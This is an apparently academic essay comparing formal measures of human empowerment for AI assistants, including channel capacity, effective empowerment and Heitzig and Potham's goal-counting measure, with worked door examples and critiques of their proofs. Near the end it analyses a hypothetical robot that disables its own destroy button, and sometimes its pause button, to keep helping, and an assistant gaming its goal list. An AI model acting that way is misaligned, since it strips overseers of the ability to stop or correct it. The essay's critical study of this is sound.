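The external reading is partly convincing for an assistant. A designer is unlikely to accidentally give a blue mural the weight meant for treatment. But a designer who takes the goals from a ready-made state space may never look at the weights, and the assistant may favour Door A even though nobody decided that it should. The theorem is more useful as a warning about this kind of design than as a reason to stop worrying about the weights.

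In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes an explicit probability distribution over what an agent might want. Every possible world has the same expected value to the agent, values are as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it, and the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. Under these assumptions, neither of two single acts is more likely to be the better one. Gallow still finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. In the hallway, for example, if the values of the five goals are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each goal is equally likely to be the person's favourite. Three of the five are behind Door A, so the favourite is there with probability 3/5.

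This is the same three fifths as in the table, and here it is a real probability. But it assumes that the values a person places on the goals are independent, which is doubtful for goals that resemble each other. Someone who likes all the colours equally has in effect one value for murals, so for them the chance that the best goal is behind Door A is one third.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Suppose the hallway had fifty doors, one with three goals behind it and the rest with two each. The door with three goals would be the best single guess, but it would be wrong for 98 people out of 101.

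The bias towards more choices can also favour danger over safety. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Most of the possible plans begin with playing, so, other things equal, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to stop. An assistant that rated a person's situation by counting the plans open to them could likewise favour the dangerous option for that person.

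In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft posted online for discussion, Gallow says that critics of the argument should challenge how it distributes probability over desires, and asks which distribution they would use instead. Someone designing an AI assistant also has to decide which distribution to use.

### When the weights drop out

Tarsney uses two situations to prove that power cannot always rank an agent's options. Each can be pictured as a restaurant with five dishes. In the first, a diner can veto one dish and then gets one of the other four at random. In the second, a diner can request a dish and gets it with probability 3/7, or gets each of the others with probability 1/7.

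A diner who can eat anything except the dish with nuts is certain of a good meal at the first restaurant and has a 6/7 chance of one at the second. A diner who likes only the soup has a 1/4 chance at the first and 3/7 at the second. Tarsney calls agents like the first diner "easy to please" and agents like the second "hard to please". Neither restaurant treats any dish specially, so relabelling the dishes changes nothing, and the ranking of the restaurants depends entirely on which kind of diner is more common. Patience does not help either, because Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome and do not discount.

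The example shows that a designer also chooses what form a goal takes. If every goal on the list is a single state, the assistant treats everyone as hard to please and would send the diner with the nut allergy to the second restaurant. To represent that diner, the list needs a goal that four of the five dishes would each satisfy.

In some comparisons, the weights don't affect which option ranks higher. Door C beats doing nothing under any weights, because it improves the chance of every goal. Tarsney proves a more general result: if one situation expands the range of achievable probabilities in every direction, then every agent prefers it, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Extra money can come close to meeting this condition, and the ability to bring about any outcome with near certainty comes closer still. But Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely if ever meet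 it, because most choices give up some possibilities to gain others.

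## Measuring influence without naming goals

A designer who cannot decide which goals to list, or how to represent them, might prefer a measure without goals. Empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, uses only the actions a person could take and the states that could follow. It needs no reward function or weighted list of goals, so the designer seems to have nothing left to choose.

### Influence in bits

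The definition starts from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Imagine an observer who cannot see what the person in the hallway does but can see where they end up. The mutual information between the action A and the resulting state S is how much the observer learns about the action, on average:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ], summed over all actions a and states s

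Here p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, p(s|a) is the probability that this action leads to state s, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If every action leads to the same states with the same probabilities, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the observer learns nothing.

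Mutual information depends on how often the person takes each action. Someone who always paints the wall red gives the observer nothing to learn, even if they could have painted it blue. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest value that any choice of p(a) could give:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Channel capacity is the most information that a telephone line or radio link can carry. Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as such a link, with a person's actions as the input and what they sense as the output. To measure influence over several steps, they treat each sequence of actions as one input and what the person senses after the last action as the output. The resulting capacity describes what the person could do, whether or not they do it.

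If every action has only one possible result, capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach. Klyubin and colleagues calculated capacity for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze, allowing five moves. The values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to about 11 and 46 reachable cells.

### The doors in bits

In the three-door example, suppose the person tries for one of the goals that the assistant's action leaves possible. The capacity then depends on what happens when an attempt fails, which did not affect POWER.

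| Assistant's action | Bits if a failed attempt leaves the person in the hallway | Bits if a failed attempt produces one of the other four outcomes at random |
|---|---|---|
| Open Door A | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Open Door B | 1 | 1 |
| Open Door C | 1.04 | 0.23 |
| Do nothing | 0.46 | 0 |

Door A offers three certain outcomes, so its capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Door C offers five uncertain ones. If failure leaves the person in the hallway, an observer learns log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when the attempt succeeds and nothing when it fails, so the capacity is 0.45 × 2.32, or about 1.04 bits. If failure produces a random other outcome, a red wall might mean that the person wanted red or that they failed to get something else, and most of the information is lost. When the assistant does nothing, random failure gives each of the five outcomes a 0.2 chance whatever the person tries, so their actions have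 no influence.

A maximizer opens Door A in both columns, even though no one has specified m. But capacity can rank a worse option higher. Suppose failures behind Door C are random, while failures when the assistant does nothing leave the person in the hallway. Doing nothing then scores 0.46 bits and Door C scores 0.23, although Door C more than doubles the chance of reaching each goal. Capacity measures how clearly outcomes reflect actions, not how likely people are to get what they want. Heitzig and Potham prove an inequality between capacity and their measure of attainment, but only when people are fully rational and each final state is a goal.

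### The state description as a goal set

The 1.58 bits for Door A assume that the state includes the colour of the mural. If the model records only "a mural", Door A has one outcome and 0 bits, so the assistant opens Door B, as it did with equal weights. If the person can also choose to stay in the hallway, and the state records this, Door A rises to 2 bits and Door B to 1.58. A list of distinguishable states therefore functions as a goal set, even though nobody has called its entries goals.

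Klyubin and colleagues observed the same effect with an agent that could push a box around a grid. When the agent could not perceive the box, every position had the same empowerment. When it could, empowerment was highest near the box, because the agent could now distinguish outcomes that had already been possible. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of what to perceive explicit by including in its formula a "sensor", a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count.

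Adding more detail does not solve the problem. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, consider an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so every situation scores the same and the measure no longer guides the agent. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods too powerful to find any situation better than another. An assistant whose model recorded the person's every movement could likewise give all the doors the same score.

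Detail can also draw the assistant towards things nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can activate one of two interfaces for three steps. One lets the person reach any of four goals. The other lets them flip one of seven switches at each step, but the switches affect none of the goals. The person can also leave the switches alone, so they have eight choices per step and 512 possible histories, which gives a capacity of 9 bits. The useful interface allows 13 histories (reaching one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reaching none), which gives 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes capacity therefore activates the switches, and the person reaches no goal.

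A designer could fix this by leaving the switches out of the state, but that requires knowing that nobody cares about them. Writing a list of goals requires the same judgement, but here the designer makes it in the part of the program that describes the world, where other people are less likely to look for it.

Even with a well-chosen state description, capacity does not measure whether people get what they are trying for. Suppose someone secretly rewires two buttons so that each does what the other used to do. The capacity is unchanged, because the outcome still gives just as much information about which button the person pressed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for *goal revelation*, the information that events carry about the person's goal. In their example, two goals that the person attains 90% of the time give 0.9 bits. After a swap, the person never attains either goal,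 but the figure is still 0.9. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button, but the measure is the same whether they notice or not.

### The weights inside a capacity

Capacity does use weights, because it takes a maximum over p(a), and the calculation finds these weights itself. A result that goes back to work by Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko in 1979 explains what they are. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution p is from a reference distribution q:

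D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [ p(s) / q(s) ]

The result is an identity:

max over p(a) of I(A; S) = min over q of max over a of D( p(s|a) ‖ q )

On the right, we choose a single reference distribution over states to make its largest distance from any action's results as small as possible. That minimised distance is the capacity. For Door A, the best reference gives each colour a probability of 1/3, which puts every action log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits away. If the reference gave red 1/2 and the other colours 1/4 each, red would be only 1 bit away, but blue and green would each be 2 bits away.

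*Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) states the result for data compression, the setting Gallager was working in. Suppose a friend has to report the colour of the mural in as few bits as possible, using a code fixed in advance. If the friend knew that the person would paint the wall red, no message would be needed. A code that has to work for any plan needs more bits, and the smallest possible worst-case excess equals the capacity.

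The weights in a capacity are therefore the ones that make the person's actions hardest to anticipate, not an estimate of what anyone wants. Behind Door A, the three colours get equal weights. A fourth action that produced a random colour would get a weight of zero, even if some people preferred it, because its results would match the reference exactly and so adding it would not raise the capacity.

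### Preparing for any reward

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses this identity to connect information with reward. The paper studies agents that practise before anyone gives them a task. Such an agent learns a set of policies, called *skills*, by maximizing the mutual information between the skill it uses and the states it visits. This leads the skills to reach states that are as different from each other as possible.

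In their theorem, the agent first settles on a starting distribution ρ over states. An adversary, who knows ρ, then picks a reward function. The agent can move to a new distribution ρ*, but it pays for whatever reward it still misses and for the distance it moves:

cost = regret of ρ* + D( ρ* ‖ ρ )

The smallest penalty the agent can guarantee equals the maximum information between skills and states, and the best starting distribution is the average over the skills. Behind Door A, the agent would start with probability 1/3 on each colour. The adversary can make the reward for one colour so large that the agent has to shift all its probability to that colour, which incurs a penalty of about 1.58 bits.

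Eysenbach and colleagues note that the agent does not learn a best policy for every reward function. Under a regularity condition, it learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while the number of possible best policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. They also describe the adaptation step as idealized, because the agent moves directly from one state distribution to another without having to explore.

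The theorem applies to an agent preparing itself in a fixed environment, not to an assistant that changes the environment. The lowest worst-case adaptation penalty that the agent can guarantee equals the capacity, so an assistant that raises the capacity also raises this penalty. The penalty is 1.58 bits for Door A, 1 bit for Door B, and zero for a corridor with a single exit. Regret is measured only against the best that the environment allows, so removing an option never counts as a loss. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer Door A.

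### What people actually do

Vivek Myers and colleagues tried to connect empowerment to a person's reward directly in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which also reports tests of their method in simulated games. They replace capacity with *effective empowerment*, the information that a person's actions carry under the policy they actually follow:

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I( aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ )

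Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step. The assistant can estimate this from observed behaviour, without working out what the person could do if they acted differently.

Using actual behaviour brings the goal distribution back, because the frequencies of people's attempts supply the weights. Suppose people in the hallway keep trying for what they want, even if the open door makes it impossible. In that case they stay in the hallway, and the state records that they stayed. If they want the five goals equally often, their attempts carry 1.92 bits when Door A is open and 1.37 when Door B is. If only 30% want a mural, split equally among the colours, and 35% want each of the other two goals, the figures are 1.36 for Door A and 1.58 for Door B. The assistant therefore switches from Door A to Door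 B, as it did under POWER when m fell from 0.6 to 0.3.

This is better than a made-up list because the weights come from real people. But behaviour also includes habits and mistakes, and the measure treats them all alike. Someone who picks a colour at random behind Door A has 1.58 bits of effective empowerment. Someone who always tries for medical treatment has 0 bits whichever door is open, because their action is completely predictable, so the assistant has no reason to open the door they need. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximizing this kind of information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because the first needs randomness, which the second tends to avoid.

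Myers and colleagues also offer a geometric picture, in which effective empowerment is the size of the set of futures a person can bring about. The picture rests on their Remark 3.1, which equates mutual information with the divergence between the average future and the furthest achievable one. They state the remark for a fixed policy of the person, but it holds only if that policy reaches capacity, so the picture describes capacity rather than the quantity the assistant maximizes. Mutual information is the average divergence over the actions a person takes. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the divergences are all equal for the distribution that maximizes information. For any other distribution, the average is smaller than the largest. Someone behind Door A who paints red, blue and green with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has about 1.30 bits of mutual information, but green is 3.32 bits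 from their average future.

### A theorem linking influence to reward

The main theorem in the paper by Myers and colleagues makes three assumptions.

- The person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of that action to them. At β = 0 they act at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more reliably.
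- The person's reward function comes from a uniform distribution over a scaled simplex. A simplex is the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, here with one number for each state.
- The environment is *ergodic*, which here means that for some pair of policies the person has a positive chance of reaching every state.

Under these assumptions, the theorem gives the following inequality for γ close enough to 1:

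√E ≤ (β/e) × J

J is the person's value averaged over reward functions and starting states, and e is about 2.718. If the inequality holds, high effective empowerment guarantees at least a certain average reward.

The proof has four steps.

1. As γ approaches 1, the future state s⁺ moves further away, and a single action has less and less effect on it. What remains depends on the person's long-run habits, which depend on their reward function R. So the actions carry no more information about the distant state than about R.
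2. The information between the actions and R is the entropy of the actions (their unpredictability) minus their entropy when R is known. With k possible actions, the first term is at most log k.
3. If the values of the actions lie between 0 and 1, the entropy of a Boltzmann-rational person's choice is at least log k − (β/e)². The information about R is therefore at most (β/e)².
4. Lemma B.3 replaces this bound with (β/e)² times the square of the person's average value. Taking square roots gives the theorem.

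The third step is sound, and a standard bound on variance gives a tighter limit of β²/8, but the fourth step does not follow from it. If action values differ by at most w under a given reward function, the third step limits the information for that function to (βw/e)². The limit over all reward functions therefore involves the average of w². Lemma B.3 changes this limit in two ways.

It moves the average inside the square, which can make the limit too low because the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Suppose people are behind Door B with β = 1. If everyone cares fully about getting either treatment or home, half wanting each, they choose correctly 73% of the time and their choices carry 0.111 nats of information about what they want (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If only one person in ten cares and the rest are indifferent, the choices carry 0.011 nats.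 The average of w² is then 0.1, which gives a valid limit of 0.0135 nats. The square of the average w is 0.01, which gives a limit of 0.00135 nats, about an eighth of the information the choices actually carry.

Lemma B.3 also replaces w, the difference that a choice makes, with the value that the person obtains. When everyone cares, w is 1 and the limit is 0.135 nats, which is above the actual information of 0.111 nats. Using the value obtained, 0.73, lowers the limit to 0.072 nats, which is less than the actual information.

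The end of the proof has another gap. It relies on a comparison of the two sides in the limit as γ approaches 1 to show that the inequality already holds for large γ. But both sides can shrink to zero while the side that should be smaller stays larger. For example, √(1 − γ) and 1 − γ both approach zero as γ approaches 1, but √(1 − γ) is larger for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

### Two rooms

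These gaps alone do not make the theorem false, but a small example shows that it is not true in general. Suppose a person chooses at every step which of two rooms to be in next, and the assistant cannot affect anything. Myers and colleagues describe the rewards as having zero mean, but their printed formula gives a negative mean, so the example subtracts the average before scaling. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, √E is about 0.07, while (β/e) × J is about 0.0003. The ratio grows as γ approaches 1.

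The inequality fails because the second assumption scales rewards down by 1 − γ. One choice of room then makes almost no difference to the person's total reward, so a Boltzmann-rational person chooses nearly at random. These choices still determine where the person goes, so they count as influence, but they yield almost no reward.

If rewards are non-negative instead, J is about 0.5 and the right-hand side is about 0.18, so the inequality holds in this example. But the person would get nearly all of that reward by moving between the rooms at random. Adding a constant to every reward can make the inequality true without making anyone better at getting what they want.

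Only the limit from the third step still holds. The information that a single choice carries about R is at most (β/e)² times the average of w². So choices can reveal a lot about what people want only if a lot is at stake for them, though this doesn't determine which door an assistant should open.

### The distribution behind the theorem

Even a repaired theorem would depend on the uniform distribution over rewards. Each reward function in that distribution has one number per state, so merging the mural colours changes the distribution, just as it changes equal weights.

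Myers and colleagues note that the argument also works for some other distributions, but in general it needs "a correction term to incentivize states that are more likely" across those distributions. To supply that term, a designer would have to know which states people are more likely to want, and empowerment was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### What a lower bound leaves open

Even if the inequality held, it would only guarantee a minimum average reward for each level of effective empowerment, and the assistant could raise that minimum while lowering the reward itself. For example, when β = e, the inequality becomes √E ≤ J, where E is effective empowerment and J is the person's average reward. Suppose one policy gives E = 0.04 and J = 0.9, and another gives E = 0.09 and J = 0.3. Both satisfy the inequality, with guaranteed minimums of 0.2 and 0.3. An assistant that maximizes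 effective empowerment would choose the second policy, under which the person's average reward is two thirds lower.

The guarantee also weakens as people get better at pursuing their goals, because the minimum is e√E/β. For the same effective empowerment, doubling β halves the minimum.

Myers and colleagues, like Cannell, acknowledge that empowerment could count against having children, because a family with a child can travel to fewer places on holiday.

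## Counting the goals a person can reach

The measure that Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2026 starts from an explicit list of goals, unlike capacity and effective empowerment. The assistant estimates how likely the person would be to reach each goal if they pursued it, then counts the goals, giving less weight to those the person is less likely to reach.

### The chance of reaching one goal

A goal g is a set of states, namely those in which the person has what they want. The person's goal-attainment capability C for that goal depends on the current state s:

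C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g
C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside g
C(s, g) = γ × E[ C(s′, g) ] otherwise

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation is conditional on the person pursuing g. The third line is a Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Heitzig and Potham truncate it at the first success, so staying in the goal adds no value. For white coffee in the kitchen without milk, C is the value of that state, about 0.65.

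Heitzig and Potham start from six conditions. For example, C must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and 1 exactly when the person has attained it. A family of formulas meets these conditions, and they choose the simplest, which they consider more honest than adding conditions that would be hard to defend.

The goal set already matters at this stage if other people are around. The assistant doesn't know what they want either, so it averages their behaviour over all their possible goals. The estimated chance that this person will find the treatment room unoccupied then depends partly on how many of the goals listed for everyone else involve using it.

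### Adding up the goals

Individual power, in bits, is:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over every goal g in the goal set

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and reduces the credit for goals the person might fail to reach. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits for any such ζ. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
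|---|---|
| I1, neutrality | Power depends on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. |
| I2 | Power rises continuously as the capability for any goal rises. |
| I3, independence | A goal with the same capability in two situations does not affect which situation has more power. |
| I4, unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the person cannot reach leaves their power unchanged. |
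| I5, reliability | Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. |
| I6, delay | Discounting every capability by the same factor does not change how situations rank. |
| I7, additivity | If a person makes choices in two unconnected parts of the world, the bits add up. |

The first four axioms lead to a sum that applies the same function to every capability. I5 makes that function convex, so one goal the person is certain to reach counts for more than two goals they each have a 50% chance of reaching. I6 makes the function a power, C^ζ, and I7 adds the logarithm.

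The neutrality axiom imposes equal weights. Without it, a goal such as treatment could have its own function and count for more than a blue mural. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues rewrite the formula to show the equal weights. If someone draws one of N goals at random, with equal chances, and "success" has probability C^ζ, then individual power is log₂ N plus the logarithm of the overall probability of success. At ζ = 2, success means reaching the goal in each of two independent attempts. So although the assistant holds no belief about the person's goal, it would rank situations the same way if it believed all N goals were equally likely.

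Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, a condition they call *coverage*. Coverage guarantees that the person always has a capability of 1 for some goal, so their power is never negative. Even a list whose only goal is "anything at all" satisfies coverage, and it gives everyone zero bits of power in every state.

Coverage also fits poorly with two of the axioms. I6 compares a state with another whose capabilities are all higher by the same factor, but under coverage one capability is already at the maximum of 1, so I6 never applies. The proof that uses I7 multiplies the capabilities for two unconnected goals, which discounts twice for a delay that happens only once. For goals one step away, with γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, the discrepancy is only about 0.03 bits, but the axioms still support the formula less firmly than the proposition suggests. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues,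 who include Heitzig, later replaced coverage with the opposite rule, that no goal is attained at the start.

### The doors and the exponent

If we ignore discounting and coverage for a moment, the chances in the three-door example are the capabilities.

| Assistant's action | Sum at ζ = 2 | Bits at ζ = 2 | Bits as ζ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Door A | 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Open Door B | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
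| Open Door C | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Do nothing | 0.20 | −2.32 | 0 |

As ζ approaches 1, the doors rank as they did under POWER with equal weights. Door A ranks first at every permitted ζ, but Door B overtakes Door C when ζ rises above about 1.15. If Door A is locked, an assistant with ζ = 1.1 chooses Door C, which gives the person a moderate chance of reaching each of the five goals, while an assistant with ζ = 2 chooses Door B, which makes two goals certain and three impossible.

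Heitzig and Potham's main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance alone picks the outcome, with equal probabilities, the person has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. Doing nothing in the hallway therefore gives −log₂ 5, or about −2.32 bits. The symmetry makes the scale tidy, but it is a weak reason to prefer Door B to Door C for someone who wants a mural.

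The effect of the exponent also depends on the list of goals. Suppose the designer adds goals that only Door C serves, such as visiting a library or a gym, each again with a chance of 0.45. When ζ is close to 1, two extra goals put Door C ahead of Door A. When ζ = 2, it takes ten, but these could all be versions of the library visit rather than different activities. Judging whether ζ = 2 is too high therefore requires knowing how finely the list divides activities into goals.

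Splitting a goal can even lower power if the person does not control the detail. If someone is certain to get a mural but its colour is random, with three equally likely options, the single goal "a mural" adds 1 to the sum. With ζ = 2, the three colour goals together add only 3 × (1/3)², or 1/3.

The designer could restore coverage by listing "being in the hallway" as a goal. This adds 1 to every sum, and the scores become 2.00, 1.58, 1.01 and 0.26 bits. The order stays the same, but the gap between opening Door A and doing nothing shrinks from 3.9 bits to 1.7. The size of such gaps matters when an assistant has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

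### How counting goals relates to capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a one-step choice, individual power is at least as large as channel capacity if every final outcome is its own goal, ζ is 1 and the person always takes the action most likely to reach the goal. A short proof uses the identity from the previous section, which says that capacity is the largest distance between a reference distribution and the results of any action, when the reference is chosen to make that largest distance as small as possible.

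1. For each outcome, take the highest probability that any action gives it. Call the total of these probabilities Z.
2. Divide each of them by Z, so that they sum to one, and use the result as the reference distribution.
3. No action makes an outcome more than Z times as likely as the reference does, so no action is more than log₂ Z bits away.
4. Capacity is therefore at most log₂ Z, which is the person's individual power.

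Behind Door C, the person can reach each of five outcomes with probability 0.45 at best, so Z is 2.25 and power is 1.17 bits. If failed attempts produce a random other outcome, capacity is only 0.23 bits. For larger ζ, power is still at least as large as a reduced capacity, which subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty left about the outcome once the action is known.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction, a lower bound on capacity. An observer who sees the outcome and guesses that the person wanted it will be right at least as often as the person's average capability. Outcomes must therefore carry a certain amount of information about goals, and capacity must be at least that amount. An average capability of 0.45 over five goals guarantees a capacity of at least 0.23 bits, which is the whole capacity of Door C with random failures.

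They also simulated 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes, where each outcome was a goal. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, compared with 0.274 for the guaranteed minimum and 1.228 for individual power. Within groups of 50 situations, the rankings by capacity and by individual power had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 means the same order. The two measures can therefore rank situations differently even when goals and outcomes match perfectly.

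When the listed goals don't match the possible states, individual power can drop below capacity. If the list contains only "a mural" but the state includes the mural's colour, Door A has 1.58 bits of capacity and 0 bits of individual power. A person's mistakes can have the same effect, because they lower individual power but leave capacity unchanged.

### Comparing people

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, point out that earlier work on empowering assistants assumed a single person helped in isolation. Heitzig and Potham's assistant instead combines the individual powers I_h of everyone affected:

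P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h), summed over all people h

A larger ξ (xi) gives more protection to people with little power. With ξ = 1, no gain for one person who starts with 1 bit can make up for reducing another person from 1 bit to none. Heitzig and Potham then combine P over time and over possible futures, with an aversion to uncertainty.

This comparison requires different people's goals to be listed at a similar level of detail. For example, suppose a painter can certainly paint a mural, a patient can certainly have either of two treatments, and the assistant can double the options of one of them. If the mural counts as one goal, the painter has 0 bits and the patient has 1, so the assistant helps the painter. If the designer lists ten colours of mural as separate goals, the painter has 3.32 bits and appears better off, so the assistant helps the patient. This is the opposite of the effect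 in the hallway, where a longer list of colours drew the assistant towards murals.

The weights on goals matter less when people are interchangeable. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham had an assistant divide money between two people. With each unit of money, a person can settle one feature of the world that a coin toss would otherwise decide, and a goal specifies the values of some of these features. An equal split was best whether all goals had equal weight, more specific goals had less weight, or the weight doubled with each extra feature a goal specified.

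### What the assistant would do

Heitzig and Potham derive the assistant's likely behaviour in several small situations. Some of these results depend much more than others on which goals are listed.

Suppose an assistant offers a person k options, each leading to a different goal. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, they pick the right option with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). Adding options makes more goals available but also makes mistakes more likely, and power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, and the person picks the wrong one almost half the time. A menu that maximizes power may therefore still overwhelm the person.

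The result depends on every option being a separate goal. Suppose the options are shades of paint, half of them blue and half green, and the only goals are "blue" and "green". The person then gets the right colour with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), or about 0.95, however many shades there are, so the assistant has no reason to prefer one length over another.

**Asking for confirmation.** A person wants the assistant to do either A or B but names the wrong one 10% of the time. The assistant can act on the first order or ask for confirmation a set number of times, starting again if the answers conflict. With γ = 0.99, acting at once gives the person a capability of 0.891 for either goal. Asking once raises it to 0.964, and asking twice gives 0.958, so the assistant asks once. Changing the weights on A and B doesn't affect this choice, because the capability is the same for both goals. Changing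 ζ doesn't affect it either.

Adding a goal can reverse the result. If the list also contains "A at the very next step", as it might when A is calling an ambulance, only an assistant that never asks can satisfy that goal. At ζ = 2, the sum is then 2.38 for acting at once and 1.86 for asking once.

**Making commitments.** People cannot plan around an assistant if they don't know how it will react. Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant does best by binding itself to the policy it would have followed anyway, provided that the person is rational and no goal on the list depends on whether the assistant has committed itself. The second condition excludes, for example, the goal of keeping the assistant's future behaviour open.

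In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a robot decides whether its pause and destroy buttons work. A person has y bits of power over ordinary goals while the robot is running and x bits while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds one bit to the person's power. The robot expects the person to want it paused a fraction p of the time, and to press the destroy button with some small probability at each step. It usually enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. If it expects to be paused often, or considers its help very valuable, it disables both. With y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, it allows pausing if p is below about 1/11.

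That threshold is too high. Their appendix reuses formulas from the 2025 version, which measured power as a number of goals, although x and y are now in bits. A difference of ten bits means 1,024 times as many goals, not 11% more. With bits throughout, and the parameters for inequality between people and over time both set to 1, enabling the pause button is better than disabling both buttons only if:

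0.99 p × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

If the difference is ten bits, the robot allows pausing only when p is below about 1/1,000. Whether it allows pausing therefore depends heavily on y − x, which in turn depends on the designer's list of goals. If a person can reach four goals alone and eight with the robot, the difference is one bit, and the robot always allows pausing. If the designer adds 56 goals that need the robot's help, the difference is four bits, and the robot allows pausing only when p is below about 1/15.

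The value of the pause button also depends on how the goals are listed. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham added being paused as one more goal to a list of about a hundred, which made the button worth 0.014 bits. In 2026, they combined each ordinary goal with each button setting ("a mural with the robot paused", "a mural with the robot running"), which made the button worth a full bit.

The goals they spell out concern only whether the robot is paused and whether it is destroyed. Reasons for wanting the robot gone, such as privacy or learning to cook unaided, could enter the calculation only through x. If including them means the person can reach slightly more than twice as many goals without the robot as with it, then by the same calculation the robot enables the destroy button, however likely the person is to press it.

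### Making every state a goal

Heitzig and Potham themselves worry about this dependence, writing that a separate list "leads to potential distortions through misspecification and manipulation" because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. Manipulation is a risk if the assistant has any influence over the list. It could list each colour in two shades and credit a painter with one extra bit, the same reward as for doubling what the painter can really do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise warn that a robot that maximizes individual power can game the choice of goals.

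As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state in the world model a goal. If the possible futures branch like a tree, with a single route to each state, and the person pursues a distant state one step at a time, power follows from a recursion:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′), summed over the next states s′

Pr(s′) is the chance that the person reaches s′ next if they try to. The 1 counts the current state, so coverage holds automatically. The designer no longer writes a list of goals, and the computer no longer has to add them up one by one. Without discounting, Door A scores 2.00 bits and Door B scores 1.58, the same as when the hallway is added to the list.

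These scores depend on how the model describes the world:

- If the model divides treatment into four stages (reception, consultation, scan and surgery), each stage is a state and therefore a goal. Door B rises to 2.58 bits and overtakes Door A.
- If the model records which of ten random drip patterns the paint leaves, each coloured pattern is a state that the person can reach only one time in ten. At ζ = 2, Door A drops to 0.38 bits.
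- If there are several routes to the same state, the recursion counts routes. Someone who chooses between two rooms ten times in a row has 2,047 possible histories, or 11 bits. Someone who chooses once among a thousand careers has just under 10.

The remedy makes it harder to tamper with the goals alone, since a false state would also worsen the assistant's predictions. But it also means that whoever builds the world model decides, perhaps without noticing, how much each activity counts.

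Language models might do much of this building. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Heitzig, five language models turned written descriptions into formal world models. For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of the 135 generated models passed a check that they ran and were consistent, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The main error was adding structure absent from the reference. For example, Claude Opus 5's models reproduced 31% of the reference structure on average, and only 14% of their content matched the reference.

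Djaffal and colleagues note that their comparison is sensitive to splitting and merging states, so some mismatched models may describe the same game equally well. But a measure that counts states can assign different amounts of power under two equally good descriptions. In scenarios about cultural norms, most of the language models wrote models with a different structure when the country was named. The study didn't calculate anyone's power, but an assistant that relied on such models could rate a person's options differently because a prompt mentioned where they live.

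### Learning the weights

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise between pure empowerment and inferring goals. The assistant would update a prior over goals, as in an assistance game, and replace the plain sum with an average weighted by the updated prior. Updating requires a model of how the person would act on each goal, which the assistant already has. This approach gives up neutrality and brings back the problem that behaviour cannot show whether that model is right.

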